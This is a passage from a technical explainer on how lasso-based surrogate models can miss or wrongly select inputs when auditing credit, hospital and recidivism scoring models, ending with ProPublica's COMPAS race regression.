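The noise-free case is realistic for a surrogate, since a deployed model normally gives the same applicant the same score every time. Suppose the model computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the auditor refits the surrogate by least squares on the two selected inputs. The surrogate looks good because it accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the scores, even though it includes an input the model doesn't use and omits one the model does use.

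### The irrepresentable condition

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose the lasso has selected exactly the relevant inputs, with the right signs. Each of them has a covariance of λ or −λ with the error. Now predict an irrelevant input from the relevant ones by least squares, with weights wⱼ. Its covariance with the error is λ times the sum of the weights, each taken with the sign of the corresponding true coefficient. The input stays out only if this covariance is no larger than λ, and λ cancels:

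|Σⱼ wⱼ × sign(βⱼ)| < 1

This condition must hold for every irrelevant input. Zhao and Yu call it the irrepresentable condition because it limits how well the relevant inputs can represent an irrelevant one. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, it is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right inputs with the right signs as the sample grows. In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the condition fails. If the outcome is −2x₁ + 3x₂ instead, the sum is zero and the lasso never selects x₃, although the correlations between the inputs are the same.

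By itself, the condition rules out only false inclusions. To guarantee the exact set, *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) also requires the signal to exceed a minimum that grows with λ.

The condition is demanding. Zhao and Yu show that it holds whenever every correlation is smaller in absolute value than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant inputs. For the bank's list of ten, that limit is about 0.05. They also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices of each size. With 32 inputs, the condition held for 83 percent of the matrices when four inputs were relevant and for 22 percent when eight were. With 256 inputs and 64 relevant ones, it never held. These matrices were random and did not come from credit files. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) also attributes the lasso's tendency to include many irrelevant inputs to how demanding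 this condition is.

As with the minimum signal, an auditor can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which inputs are truly relevant. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) identifies no way around this except simple bounds on the correlations, such as the one above.

Weaker guarantees still hold when the condition fails. According to *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008), the estimated coefficients can still converge to the true ones, as they do in the table when λ shrinks. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) therefore recommends the lasso as a filter that will probably keep the relevant inputs along with some irrelevant ones. According to lecture slides from ETH Zurich, however, the lasso may miss relevant inputs even at a very small λ when some inputs nearly duplicate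 combinations of others, although it usually keeps those with large coefficients.

*Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) suggests shortening the longer list by dropping the small coefficients and refitting, which often improves selection under much milder conditions. At λ = 0.1 in the example, dropping coefficients below 0.5 leaves exactly x₁ and x₂. An auditor should still check the dropped inputs, since an input with a small coefficient can still be dangerous.

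### Screening inputs one at a time

When there are thousands of candidate inputs, data teams often shorten the list before running the lasso. Marginal screening ranks the inputs by how strongly each one alone is associated with the outcome and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It can drop inputs that the lasso would select.

Suppose a credit score is y = x₁ − 0.8x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is existing debt. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because people who earn more also borrow more. The covariance of debt with the score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, since applicants with more debt lose as many points for the debt as they gain from the higher income that tends to come with it. A screen based on correlation ranks debt last, even though income alone explains only 36 percent of the variance in the score and the two inputs together explain all of it.

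As λ falls below 0.36, the lasso selects income with a coefficient of 0.36 − λ. Debt then has a covariance of −0.8(0.36 − λ) with the error, and the size of this covariance reaches λ when λ = 0.16. Below that value, the lasso selects both inputs. At λ = 0.05, the coefficients are 0.75 for income and −0.55 for debt. Lowering λ therefore recovers debt, whereas loosening the marginal screen's cut-off doesn't help until the screen keeps practically every input.

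Screening with fitted curves instead of correlations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kazemi, Shahsavani and Arashi (2017), in *A sure independence screening procedure for ultra-high dimensional partially linear additive models*, fit a spline of the outcome on each input separately and rank the inputs by the strength of the fitted curves. They keep the top n/log n inputs, where n is the number of cases, and then use two penalties to sort them into irrelevant, linear and curved inputs. With 10,000 applicants, about 1,090 of the bank's 4,000 candidates would pass the screen. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the screen almost certainly keeps every relevant input, provided that each has a minimum signal on its own. Debt doesn't meet this condition if income and debt are jointly normal, because the average score is then the same at every level of debt and the fitted curve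 is flat.

Safe screening rules have a similar name but a different purpose, which is to speed up the lasso without changing its answer. Before fitting, a safe rule works out an upper limit on the covariance that an input could have with the lasso's error. It removes the input only if that limit is below λ, in which case its coefficient would have been zero anyway. A simple version removes input j if

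|cⱼ|/λ₀ + sⱼ × s_y × (1/λ − 1/λ₀) < 1

Here cⱼ is the input's covariance with the outcome, sⱼ and s_y are the standard deviations of the input and the outcome, and λ₀ is the level at which the first input enters. For debt, cⱼ is 0, sⱼ is 1, s_y is 0.6 and λ₀ is 0.36, so the rule removes it only when λ is above 0.225. The lasso leaves debt out at every λ above 0.16, so removing it first doesn't change the lasso's answer. The rule is "safe" only in the sense that it preserves that answer, including any false omissions. If a data team reports that it screened the candidates first, the auditor should ask which kind of screening it used.

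### How proxies enter a model

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino recall the 2019 Apple Card case. Women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input.

Removing a protected trait from a lasso's candidate inputs can cause the lasso to select a proxy for it. Suppose that, in a bank's repayment records, the outcome depends on a protected trait with a coefficient of 0.5, and a postcode measure has a correlation of 0.6 with the trait but no effect of its own. Both inputs have a variance of 1. At λ = 0.1, a lasso that can use both gives the trait a coefficient of 0.4 and the postcode measure a coefficient of zero. If the bank removes the trait, the lasso selects the postcode measure, whose covariance with the outcome is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and gives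 it a coefficient of 0.2.

Several weak proxies are harder to find. For example, a deployed linear model might produce scores with a variance of 1, and ten of its inputs might each have a coefficient of 0.025 and a correlation of 0.3 with a protected trait that half the applicants have. The ten are related to one another only through the trait, which gives each pair a correlation of 0.09, and they are unrelated to the model's other inputs. Each then has a covariance of about 0.045 with the score, so a surrogate with λ = 0.05 drops all ten. The dropped inputs account for only about 1 percent of the variance in the scores, yet together they move the average scores of the two groups apart by 0.15 standard deviations.

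An auditor can detect this by adding the trait itself to the surrogate's candidates, even though the model doesn't use it. Coded as +1 and −1, the trait has a covariance of 10 × 0.025 × 0.3 = 0.075 with the score. This exceeds λ, so the lasso selects the trait but still leaves out the ten proxies. Like x₃ in Zhao and Yu's example, the trait is a low-penalty summary of several inputs. Selecting it is technically a false inclusion, but a useful one, because it gives the auditor a reason to look for proxies. Under the revised Regulation B, whether those proxies are unlawful depends largely on the lender's intention.

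### Equally accurate models that use different inputs

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, training can produce many models that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use it to derive a theorem about ranking inputs by importance. Their main example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. They usually measure an input's importance by the average size of its Shapley values.

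The theorem concerns three properties that a user might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful if it places one input above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair and leaves no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the procedure can produce two models that order some pair of inputs differently. Suppose income has the higher score in model A and the debt-to-income ratio has the higher score in model B. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking then also puts income first for model B, but a ranking faithful to model B must put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

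The proof applies only if such a pair of models exists. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does for any correlated pair of inputs if training involves chance and treats the two inputs symmetrically. Their experiments show that the inputs must also be about equally important. They trained 50 models on breast cancer data using boosted trees, a method that adds many small decision trees in sequence. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order between models 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, changed order only 2 percent of the time.

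It is less clear how different the inputs' importance has to be. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and true weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate is 48 percent in one of the paper's tables and zero in another.

The theorem is also less of a problem for an input audit than its title suggests, because an audit of one deployed model doesn't need stability. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a fixed ranking. But they also conclude that an audit for proxies is a coin flip when a proxy and a permitted input are correlated and similarly important, since two auditors who train the model with different random seeds may disagree. Those auditors have examined different models, and each may be right about their own. The audit should therefore be repeated whenever the bank retrains its model.

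### Does the lasso pick only one of a pair?

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly different methods divide importance within a correlated pair. For boosted trees, their idealised formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At r = 0.9 this is 5.3, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. For the lasso, they put the ratio at infinity for any positive correlation, reasoning that the lasso selects exactly one input from each correlated group. They did not test this experimentally.

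As a general claim it is wrong. Take y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ without noise, where both inputs have a variance of 1, their correlation r is between 0 and 1, and b₁ is at least as large as b₂, which is positive. The method used for Zhao and Yu's example shows that x₁ enters at λ = b₁ + rb₂ and x₂ at λ = b₂ + rb₂. The lasso therefore selects only one of them over a range of λ whose width is exactly b₁ − b₂. If the true weights are equal, the range has no width, and both inputs enter together with the coefficient

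b − λ/(1 + r)

With b = 1, r = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, each input gets a coefficient of 0.74, so the ratio is 1. Zhao and Yu's results also contradict the claim. Their condition always holds for two inputs whose correlation stays below 1, so the lasso keeps both relevant inputs given enough data and a suitably small λ.

The claim comes closer to the truth in small, noisy samples. The same calculation then applies with the least-squares estimates in place of the true weights, as long as both estimates are positive. Even when the true weights are equal, the estimates differ by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference is

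σ × √(2/(n(1 − r)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1 and r = 0.99, this is 1 for 200 cases and 0.1 for 20,000. In the smaller sample, there is often a wide range of λ in which the lasso selects only one input, and chance decides which. If the two inputs are exact copies, the lasso can divide the coefficient between them in any proportion without changing the fit or the penalty.

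An auditor who can query the deployed model gets outputs without noise and can usually generate many cases, so a surrogate's choice between similar inputs should be less arbitrary than a filter's. The surrogate can still drop the input with the smaller weight for some values of λ.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, consider when dropping one of two correlated inputs does harm. If the two are true substitutes, one is enough for prediction. But they may be correlated only because of how someone collected the data, and then the dropped input carries information that will matter on data collected differently. Liu and Zhang divide the cases into clusters, run the lasso in each, and restore inputs that it selects together in enough clusters. They argue that stability selection, which reruns the lasso on resampled data and keeps the inputs it selects often, can miss both correlated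 inputs because some runs select one and some the other, so neither is selected often enough. In an input audit, even true substitutes are not interchangeable if the law permits one and forbids the other.

### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models, with different random seeds, on each of 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard collection for testing machine learning methods. They looked at every pair of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if the order of any such pair differed from the majority order in more than 10 percent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 percent among the rest.

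Part of that increase probably comes from the definition, since one unstable pair is enough and a dataset with more inputs has more pairs. Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would detect a pair with a true minority share of 10 percent only about a third of the time. But a pair with a true share of 5 percent, which should pass, still fails 7.5 percent of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs with independent results, the chance of at least one failing would be 79 percent. The survey shows that unstable rankings are common, but it doesn't establish a lower bound.

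Cickovic and Serafino found problems at much weaker correlations. They simulated 50,000 cases with 50 inputs whose median absolute correlation was about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk data. The outcome was a linear combination of the inputs plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, applied four popular explanation methods to each, and repeated this 500 times. With uncorrelated inputs, the importance rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten. However, they compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, and a fitted model may use different weights. Some of the explanations may therefore describe the models correctly even where they disagree with the true weights.

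### Averaging over retrained models

To make rankings stable, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging each input's importance across them. Interchangeable inputs then have about equal average importance, and the lender reports them as tied. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 19 percent to 4 percent.

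The number of models needed depends on how close the two inputs are. For a flip rate of 5 percent it is about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two inputs and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. The flip rate for this pair was 45 percent with one model, still 45 percent with averages of ten, and 30 percent with averages of 25. The paper reports that it fell to zero with 50. But the experiment had only 50 models in total, so if no model counts twice, every average of 50 is the same average and can't disagree with itself.

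Another limitation of averaging is that it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while the bank makes its decisions with one model. Suppose that model relies heavily on postcode and hardly at all on income, and other training runs would have done the opposite. The average would give the two inputs similar importance and understate the deployed model's use of postcode. When someone needs to understand that particular model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend also reporting its individual values, with a warning.

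### Reasons for refusing credit

Caraker and colleagues note that a US lender must disclose its principal reasons for refusing an application, and they see a compliance risk in unstable importance rankings. If a lender takes its reasons from such a ranking, the stated reason for refusing the same application may be "insufficient income" after one training run and "excessive debt-to-income ratio" after another.

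The paper's own credit data give mixed support. In a simulation where income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the two changed order only 8 percent of the time. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, even though the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. In a German credit dataset, however, the type of job and having a telephone changed order 40 percent of the time. An examiner could well care about that pair, since US law has separate rules for telephones and telephone listings.

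One simulation of 10,000 applications used five income inputs (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with correlations of 0.7, and three unrelated inputs. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43 percent had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models made the decision. This result depends heavily on the set-up, since another of the paper's examples had no changes at correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. The 43 percent also includes applicants whose main reason switched from one income input to another, such as from salary to bonus. A lender that reported all five inputs as "income" would avoid such switches, and Cickovic and Serafino likewise suggest explaining models by groups of related inputs.

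Averaging the importance scores gave the same main reason every time in this simulation, and the income inputs were tied in 12 percent of cases. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling such applicants that the tied inputs are jointly the main factors, but that may not be true of the model that refused them. If a lender deploys a lasso that kept income and dropped the debt-to-income ratio, the ratio played no part in the decision, no matter how often other training runs would have selected it. The stated reasons should therefore come from the deployed model, and the lender can use the retrained models to see which reasons are likely to change at the next update.

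Even a faithful and stable reason can mislead an applicant when one input is partly computed from another. The interventional method that Chen and colleagues recommend changes one input at a time, but nobody can raise their income and keep both their debts and their debt-to-income ratio the same. If someone's income doubles and their debt payments don't change, the ratio halves, and both changes affect the score. To tell applicants what would help, the lender should recompute the ratio for each hypothetical income before rerunning the model.

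## Inputs that are rarely active

An input can drop out of the selected set because it hardly varies, even if it is uncorrelated with the other inputs. Its low variation can bring its coefficient times its standard deviation below λ. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, call this condition limited variability. A flag that is rarely on has limited variability, and so do many inputs that combine others, such as "self-employed and under 25", because few cases fall into each combination. An input can also vary enough in a full dataset but hardly at all in the subsample someone wants to study.

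Wüthrich and Zhu simulated 500 cases with 200 uncorrelated inputs. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, the rest had a coefficient of 0, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. All the inputs had the same standard deviation, which varied across designs. When the inputs' standard deviation was 0.15, the lasso almost never selected any of the five relevant inputs. At 0.5, it nearly always selected all five. With 10,000 cases and 4,000 inputs, the lasso found all five at 0.15 but almost never found any at 0.05.

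The penalty level explains these results. Wüthrich and Zhu used a classical rule from Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, which, apart from a small safety margin, is

λ = 2σ√(2 log p / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the number of inputs and n the number of cases. An irrelevant input always has some covariance with the noise by chance, and the largest of p such covariances is about σ√(2 log p / n). The rule doubles that figure to keep irrelevant inputs out, which gives λ = 0.29 for the smaller design and 0.08 for the larger one. Since the relevant coefficients are all 1, the lasso in effect compares λ with each relevant input's standard deviation, and 0.29 lies between 0.15 and 0.5.

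Other ways of choosing λ helped only partly. A rule that economists commonly use selected the fewest inputs. The λ with the lowest cross-validated error selected the most, including many irrelevant ones, and still missed some relevant inputs when the standard deviation was 0.1.

### A flag that is on in 1 percent of cases

Suppose a hospital's model combines a scan with 200 recorded inputs. One recorded input is a flag for a portable scanner, which staff bring to patients too ill to move. The flag is on in 1 percent of cases and adds 2 to the risk score. A reviewer has a log of 500 scores, five of them with the flag on, and fits a lasso surrogate that predicts the scores from the recorded inputs. The reviewer has no measurements of the scan, so its contribution to the score acts as noise with a standard deviation of 1.

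The flag's standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995, and multiplying by its coefficient gives a standardised effect of 0.199. This is below the classical λ of 0.29, so the surrogate drops the flag unless chance raises the estimated effect by about 0.09. The estimate's standard error is 1/√500 = 0.045, so the increase would have to be about two standard errors. The probability of this is 2 percent, according to a formula for the selection of binary inputs in Larsson and Wallin's *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025). With a log of this size, the flag would need a coefficient of 2.9 for its standardised effect to reach λ.

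A longer log helps because λ shrinks as the square root of n grows. At about 1,070 cases, λ falls to 0.199, but the lasso still finds the flag only half the time. The reviewer needs about 1,680 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

The same pattern appears in real text data. In *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (2018), Yan and Bien predicted hotel ratings from the adjectives in TripAdvisor reviews. With 1,700 reviews and 2,397 adjectives, the rarest word that the lasso selected was "filthy", which appeared in eight reviews (0.47 percent). The lasso gave coefficients of zero to the even rarer words "yelled", "shouted" and "blaring", although few people would use them to praise a hotel.

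### Rescaling and merging

Changing the flag's units doesn't solve the problem. Recording it as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1 raises its standard deviation tenfold, but the coefficient falls from 2 to 0.2 and their product stays at 0.199. For this reason Wüthrich and Zhu treat limited variability and small coefficients as one problem. They vary the inputs' standard deviations in early drafts and the coefficients in the final version.

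Larsson and Wallin found that dividing each flag by its variance instead of its standard deviation does make a difference. The lasso then compares the flag's coefficient alone with a threshold, however rare the flag is. If the reviewer sets that threshold so that nothing changes for a flag that is on half the time, it is 0.58 for every flag, and the portable-scanner flag, with its coefficient of 2, exceeds it 99.9 percent of the time. But with only five cases to go on, the estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.45, so about one in five irrelevant 1 percent flags also exceeds the threshold. In effect, the method gives rare inputs a lower penalty. An auditor who can check the extra entries should accept them in order to detect rare inputs that matter.

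Another option is to merge similar rare inputs. Yan and Bien grouped adjectives by meaning, using a tree built from other text, and used the data to choose which branches to merge. Their method gave "yelled", "shouted", "screaming", "crying", "blaring" and "banging" a shared negative coefficient. If three flags are each on in a different 1 percent of cases and each adds 2 to the score, the merged flag is on in 3 percent and has a standardised effect of 0.34, enough to pass 0.29. But if only one of the three affects the score, merging lowers the standardised effect from 0.199 to 0.11, so a dangerous flag merged with harmless ones becomes harder to find.

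The way inputs are coded can also affect which ones are selected. An analyst usually turns a categorical input into one flag for each category except a reference category. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) examines how such choices affect estimates that rely on the assumption that most coefficients are zero. In two of its specifications, the sign of an estimated effect depended on the constant used to centre the inputs before computing their squares and products. A reviewer should therefore ask how the data team coded each category and whether another coding changes the selected set.

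### Selecting twice

Economists have a method that is meant to tolerate omissions. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen introduced it in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (2012) under the name post-double-selection. It estimates the effect of one input, the treatment, while controlling for many others. An auditor could use it to measure how much a model's score depends on a suspected input, such as age. The model is

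Y = αD + Xβ + noise

D = Xγ + noise

where Y is the score, D is the suspected input, α is its effect and X contains the controls. The method has three steps:

1. Run the lasso of Y on X and note which controls it selects.
2. Run the lasso of D on X and note which controls it selects.
3. Regress Y on D and every control selected in either step, by ordinary least squares.

The second step catches controls that have little effect on the score but are closely tied to the suspected input. Suppose that D has no effect on the score, and that each unit of a single control with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.2 to the score and 1 to D. At λ = 0.29, the lasso in step 1 drops the control. A regression of Y on D alone then gives D a coefficient of 0.2/2 = 0.1, because D is correlated with the omitted control. Step 2 easily selects the control, and including it in the final regression removes the bias.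 *Supplementary Appendix for "Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls"* (Belloni and colleagues, 2013) uses a similar one-control model to show that selecting from the first equation alone can fail even in large samples.

A control that both steps miss still biases the estimated effect. In the simulation with 500 cases and a standard deviation of 0.15, Wüthrich and Zhu gave the five relevant controls coefficients of 1 in both equations and set D's true effect, α, to zero. The lasso almost always missed all five controls in both steps. These controls contribute 5 × 0.15² = 0.1125 to the covariance between D and Y, and D's variance is 1.1125, so the final regression estimates D's effect at about 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.045. A 95 percent interval would therefore contain zero only about 38 percent of the time, and an auditor would often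 wrongly report that the model uses D. If the true effect were −0.10, the bias would roughly cancel it and the auditor would find no effect.

The bias is largest for controls of moderate strength. At a standard deviation of 0.05, both steps miss the controls, but controls this weak have little effect. At 0.5, the method selects them.

Wüthrich and Zhu also looked for this bias in real data on 9,915 American households, estimating how much eligibility for a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, adds to total wealth. With 167 controls, post-double-selection gave $6,624, close to the $6,752 from ordinary regression on all the controls. Dropping all the controls raised the estimate to $35,670. They then drew random subsamples of 200 to 1,600 households and compared the average estimate with the full-sample one. The biases were often large even when the households far outnumbered the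 controls, and they depended heavily on λ.

The effect of λ was especially clear in a second dataset, which covered the test score gap between Black and white children. Half the recommended λ gave almost no bias in subsamples of any size. With one and a half times the recommended λ, the bias was about as large as the standard deviation of the estimates, even with 1,600 children and 78 controls.

Later work tries to remove the bias that the two steps leave. Chetverikov, Sørensen and Tsyvinski (2026), in *Triple/Double-Debiased Lasso*, estimate this bias and subtract it. In one of their simulations, this raised the share of 95 percent intervals that contained the true value from about 67 percent to about 92 percent, with intervals only slightly longer. Chernozhukov, one of the inventors of post-double-selection, addresses the same weakness with Shi in *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026).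 They point out that the remaining bias is a product of two errors, and that this product can be large when both steps miss the same pattern. In a simulation with 500 controls, 400 of them weak, they used ridge regression to combine all 500 into a single correction, which reduced the typical error by 7 to 22 percent. These corrections improve the estimate for the suspected input, but they don't identify the controls that selection missed.

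### Ordinary regression and a lower λ

When there are more cases than inputs, the reviewer can skip selection and use ordinary regression on everything. For the portable-scanner flag, the standard error is roughly

σ / (s√(n − p)) = 1 / (0.0995 × √300) = 0.58

where s is the flag's standard deviation. The coefficient of 2 is then about 3.4 standard errors from zero. An ordinary 5 percent test would detect it 93 percent of the time. But about ten of the other 199 inputs would pass the same test by chance if none of them mattered, and a correction for testing 200 inputs cuts the detection rate to about 40 percent.

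The reviewer could instead lower λ. The table compares the options, assuming that the other 199 inputs are independent of the flag and do not affect the score.

| Method | Chance of finding the flag | Irrelevant inputs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 0.291 | 2% | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.146 | 88% | 0.2 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.073 | 99.8% | 21 |
| Ordinary regression, 5% test | 93% | 10 |
| Ordinary regression, corrected for 200 tests | about 40% | 0.05 |

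Halving the classical λ helps a lot because the rule had doubled it for safety. However, these figures overstate how well the lasso performs. When inputs are correlated, it can drop a relevant input at almost any λ, while ordinary regression remains unbiased and only becomes less precise.

In Wüthrich and Zhu's simulations, intervals from ordinary regression, with standard errors designed for many controls, contained the true value about as often as they should, though they were somewhat wider than those from post-double-selection. The debiased lasso has the same weakness as post-double-selection. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) also finds that skipping selection generally leaves less bias in small samples with many weak inputs.

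Ordinary regression needs more cases than inputs, so the bank with 4,000 candidates would need well over 4,000 records. Yan and Bien also prove that if a flag is on in only k cases, the standard error of its coefficient can't fall below σ/√k, no matter how many unflagged cases the analyst adds. With five flagged cases, that minimum is about 0.45σ.

Wüthrich and Zhu advise researchers to raise the recommended λ by half and see whether the estimated treatment effect changes. This is a poor check on whether a list of inputs is complete, since the portable-scanner flag is missing at both λ = 0.29 and λ = 0.44. Lowering λ is more informative for an audit. Wüthrich and Zhu don't recommend this in general because it biased the estimated treatment effect in some designs, but an auditor who only wants a list of inputs to test doesn't have that problem.

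They also recommend, following Belloni and colleagues, always adding controls that theory or prior knowledge suggests, whatever the lasso selects. The same applies in an audit, so a reviewer who already worries about scanner type can leave that flag unpenalised. If the surrogate keeps few other inputs, the 95 percent interval for the flag's coefficient would run from about 1.1 to 2.9.

### Small on average

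Defenders of post-double-selection can fairly reply that none of this contradicts their theory. *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* allows for imperfect selection from the start. If both steps miss a control, both of its standardised coefficients must be small, at most about √(log p / n) in order of magnitude. The bias depends on their product, so k missed controls add a bias of order k log p / n. Compared with a standard error of order 1/√n, that is

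k log p / √n

which goes to zero as the data grow, provided that k and p don't grow too fast. Wüthrich and Zhu accept this, and object only that real datasets may be too small for it to help. The ratio is 1.2 in their smaller design and still 0.41 with 10,000 cases. For a dataset the size of one used to study elite colleges, with 14,238 people and 384 controls, they calculate that ten missed controls could produce a bias at least 2.4 times the standard error. One missed control would produce a bias of at least 0.27 standard errors.

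Leaving out a single rare flag has little effect on average, as the defenders say. Suppose patients scanned with the portable machine are one standard deviation older than the rest. Leaving out the flag then biases the estimated effect of age by about 0.02, less than half its standard error. It also raises the surrogate's mean squared error by 0.04, less than 4 percent of the variance in the scores.

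Those averages are small because 99 percent of patients don't have the flag. For each patient who does, the score is 2 points higher. If the hospital orders a biopsy when the score exceeds 2, and scores without the flag are normally distributed around zero, 2.3 percent of the other patients get a biopsy and 50 percent of the flagged ones do. The overall biopsy rate rises only from 2.3 to 2.8 percent, so nobody watching that rate would notice much. (The same arithmetic can hide losses for small groups of people.)

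An average also depends on where the data came from. If a second hospital uses portable scanners for half its patients, the flag adds one point to the average score there. Leaving the flag out of a surrogate fitted at the first hospital would cause a mean squared error of 0.04 at that hospital and nearly 2 at the second. A hazard that is rare in the log may be common in the next place the model is used, and the reviewer is supposed to find it before the model is used there.

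### Switching the flag on

A reviewer who can submit cases to the model can make the flag common in a test, even though it is rare among patients. The reviewer takes 500 records, switches the flag on in a random half and off in the rest, and collects the new scores. The flag's standard deviation is now 0.5, so its standardised effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. That is more than three times the classical λ, so the lasso is practically certain to keep the flag. Ordinary regression on all 200 inputs would estimate the flag's effect with a standard error of 0.12 instead of 0.58. The threshold falls to the flag's effect at about 42 test cases, compared with 1,070 cases from the log.

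| | Flag on in 1% of cases | Flag on in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0995 | 0.5 |
| Standardised effect | 0.199 | 1.0 |
| Smallest coefficient that reaches λ = 0.29 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Standard error, ordinary regression | 0.58 | 0.12 |

A reviewer who suspects one flag can change it in a single record and see how the score changes. In the lung cancer model, changing race this way moves the score by exactly 2. Random switching is more useful when there are many flags and no reason to suspect one in particular. Testing 200 flags one at a time on 500 records takes 100,500 queries, while switching all of them independently tests every flag with 500 queries. It also removes the correlations between flags, so one can't act as a proxy for another.

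But switching 200 flags on half the time produces records with about 100 flags on, whereas a real patient might have two. The model may behave differently on such records. For example, if it converts the score to a probability, that probability could already be so close to 1 that one more flag hardly changes it. Switching each flag on in only 5 percent of the test cases avoids most of this problem. A record then has about ten flags on, and the portable-scanner flag's standardised effect is 0.44, still comfortably above λ. The reviewer should also leave out impossible combinations and recompute any input that depends on a switched one.

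A reviewer who has only a log can still oversample records with the flag on. If the hospital holds 50,000 past records, about 500 have the flag on, and the reviewer can ask for 250 of those and 250 others. Choosing records by their inputs doesn't bias the coefficients of a correctly specified regression, although the flag stays correlated with other traits common among flagged patients, such as being older or sicker. Duplicating the same five flagged records doesn't work, because it also duplicates their noise and makes a chance result look certain.

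The reviewer should select inputs on the unweighted test cases. Statisticians often weight an oversampled dataset to match the population, which is right for estimating an average such as the overall biopsy rate, but here it would undo the benefit of oversampling. Flagged cases would again count as 1 percent of the total, the flag's standardised effect would return to 0.199, and the lasso would drop it at λ = 0.29. The reviewer should use the weights only afterwards, to report how many patients the flag affects.

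## Age and race in the COMPAS recidivism data

Auditors often can't query a model and have only a log of its past scores. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, were in this position in 2016 when they examined COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, does not publish the full formula. COMPAS is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines its accuracy at a jail in New Mexico.

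COMPAS takes its inputs from a questionnaire and the defendant's criminal record. It produces one score for the risk of any new crime (the general score) and another for the risk of a violent one. For each, it computes a raw score, which can take any value, and converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing the defendant with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

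### ProPublica's regression

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial. For 6,172 of these defendants, the reporters fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability of a medium or high general score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

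The coefficient for Black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica reported that, after controlling for the other inputs, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score and 77 percent more likely to get a higher violent score. The 45 percent figure matches the model's result for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new offence in the next two years. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. With five prior offences, the same coefficients give 45 and 57 percent, a relative difference of 26 percent.

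ProPublica said in its main story that this test isolated the effect of race. But race does not appear in the formula Northpointe has documented. If the documentation is right, a race coefficient can only reflect inputs that correlate with race, or a mistake in how the regression handles them.

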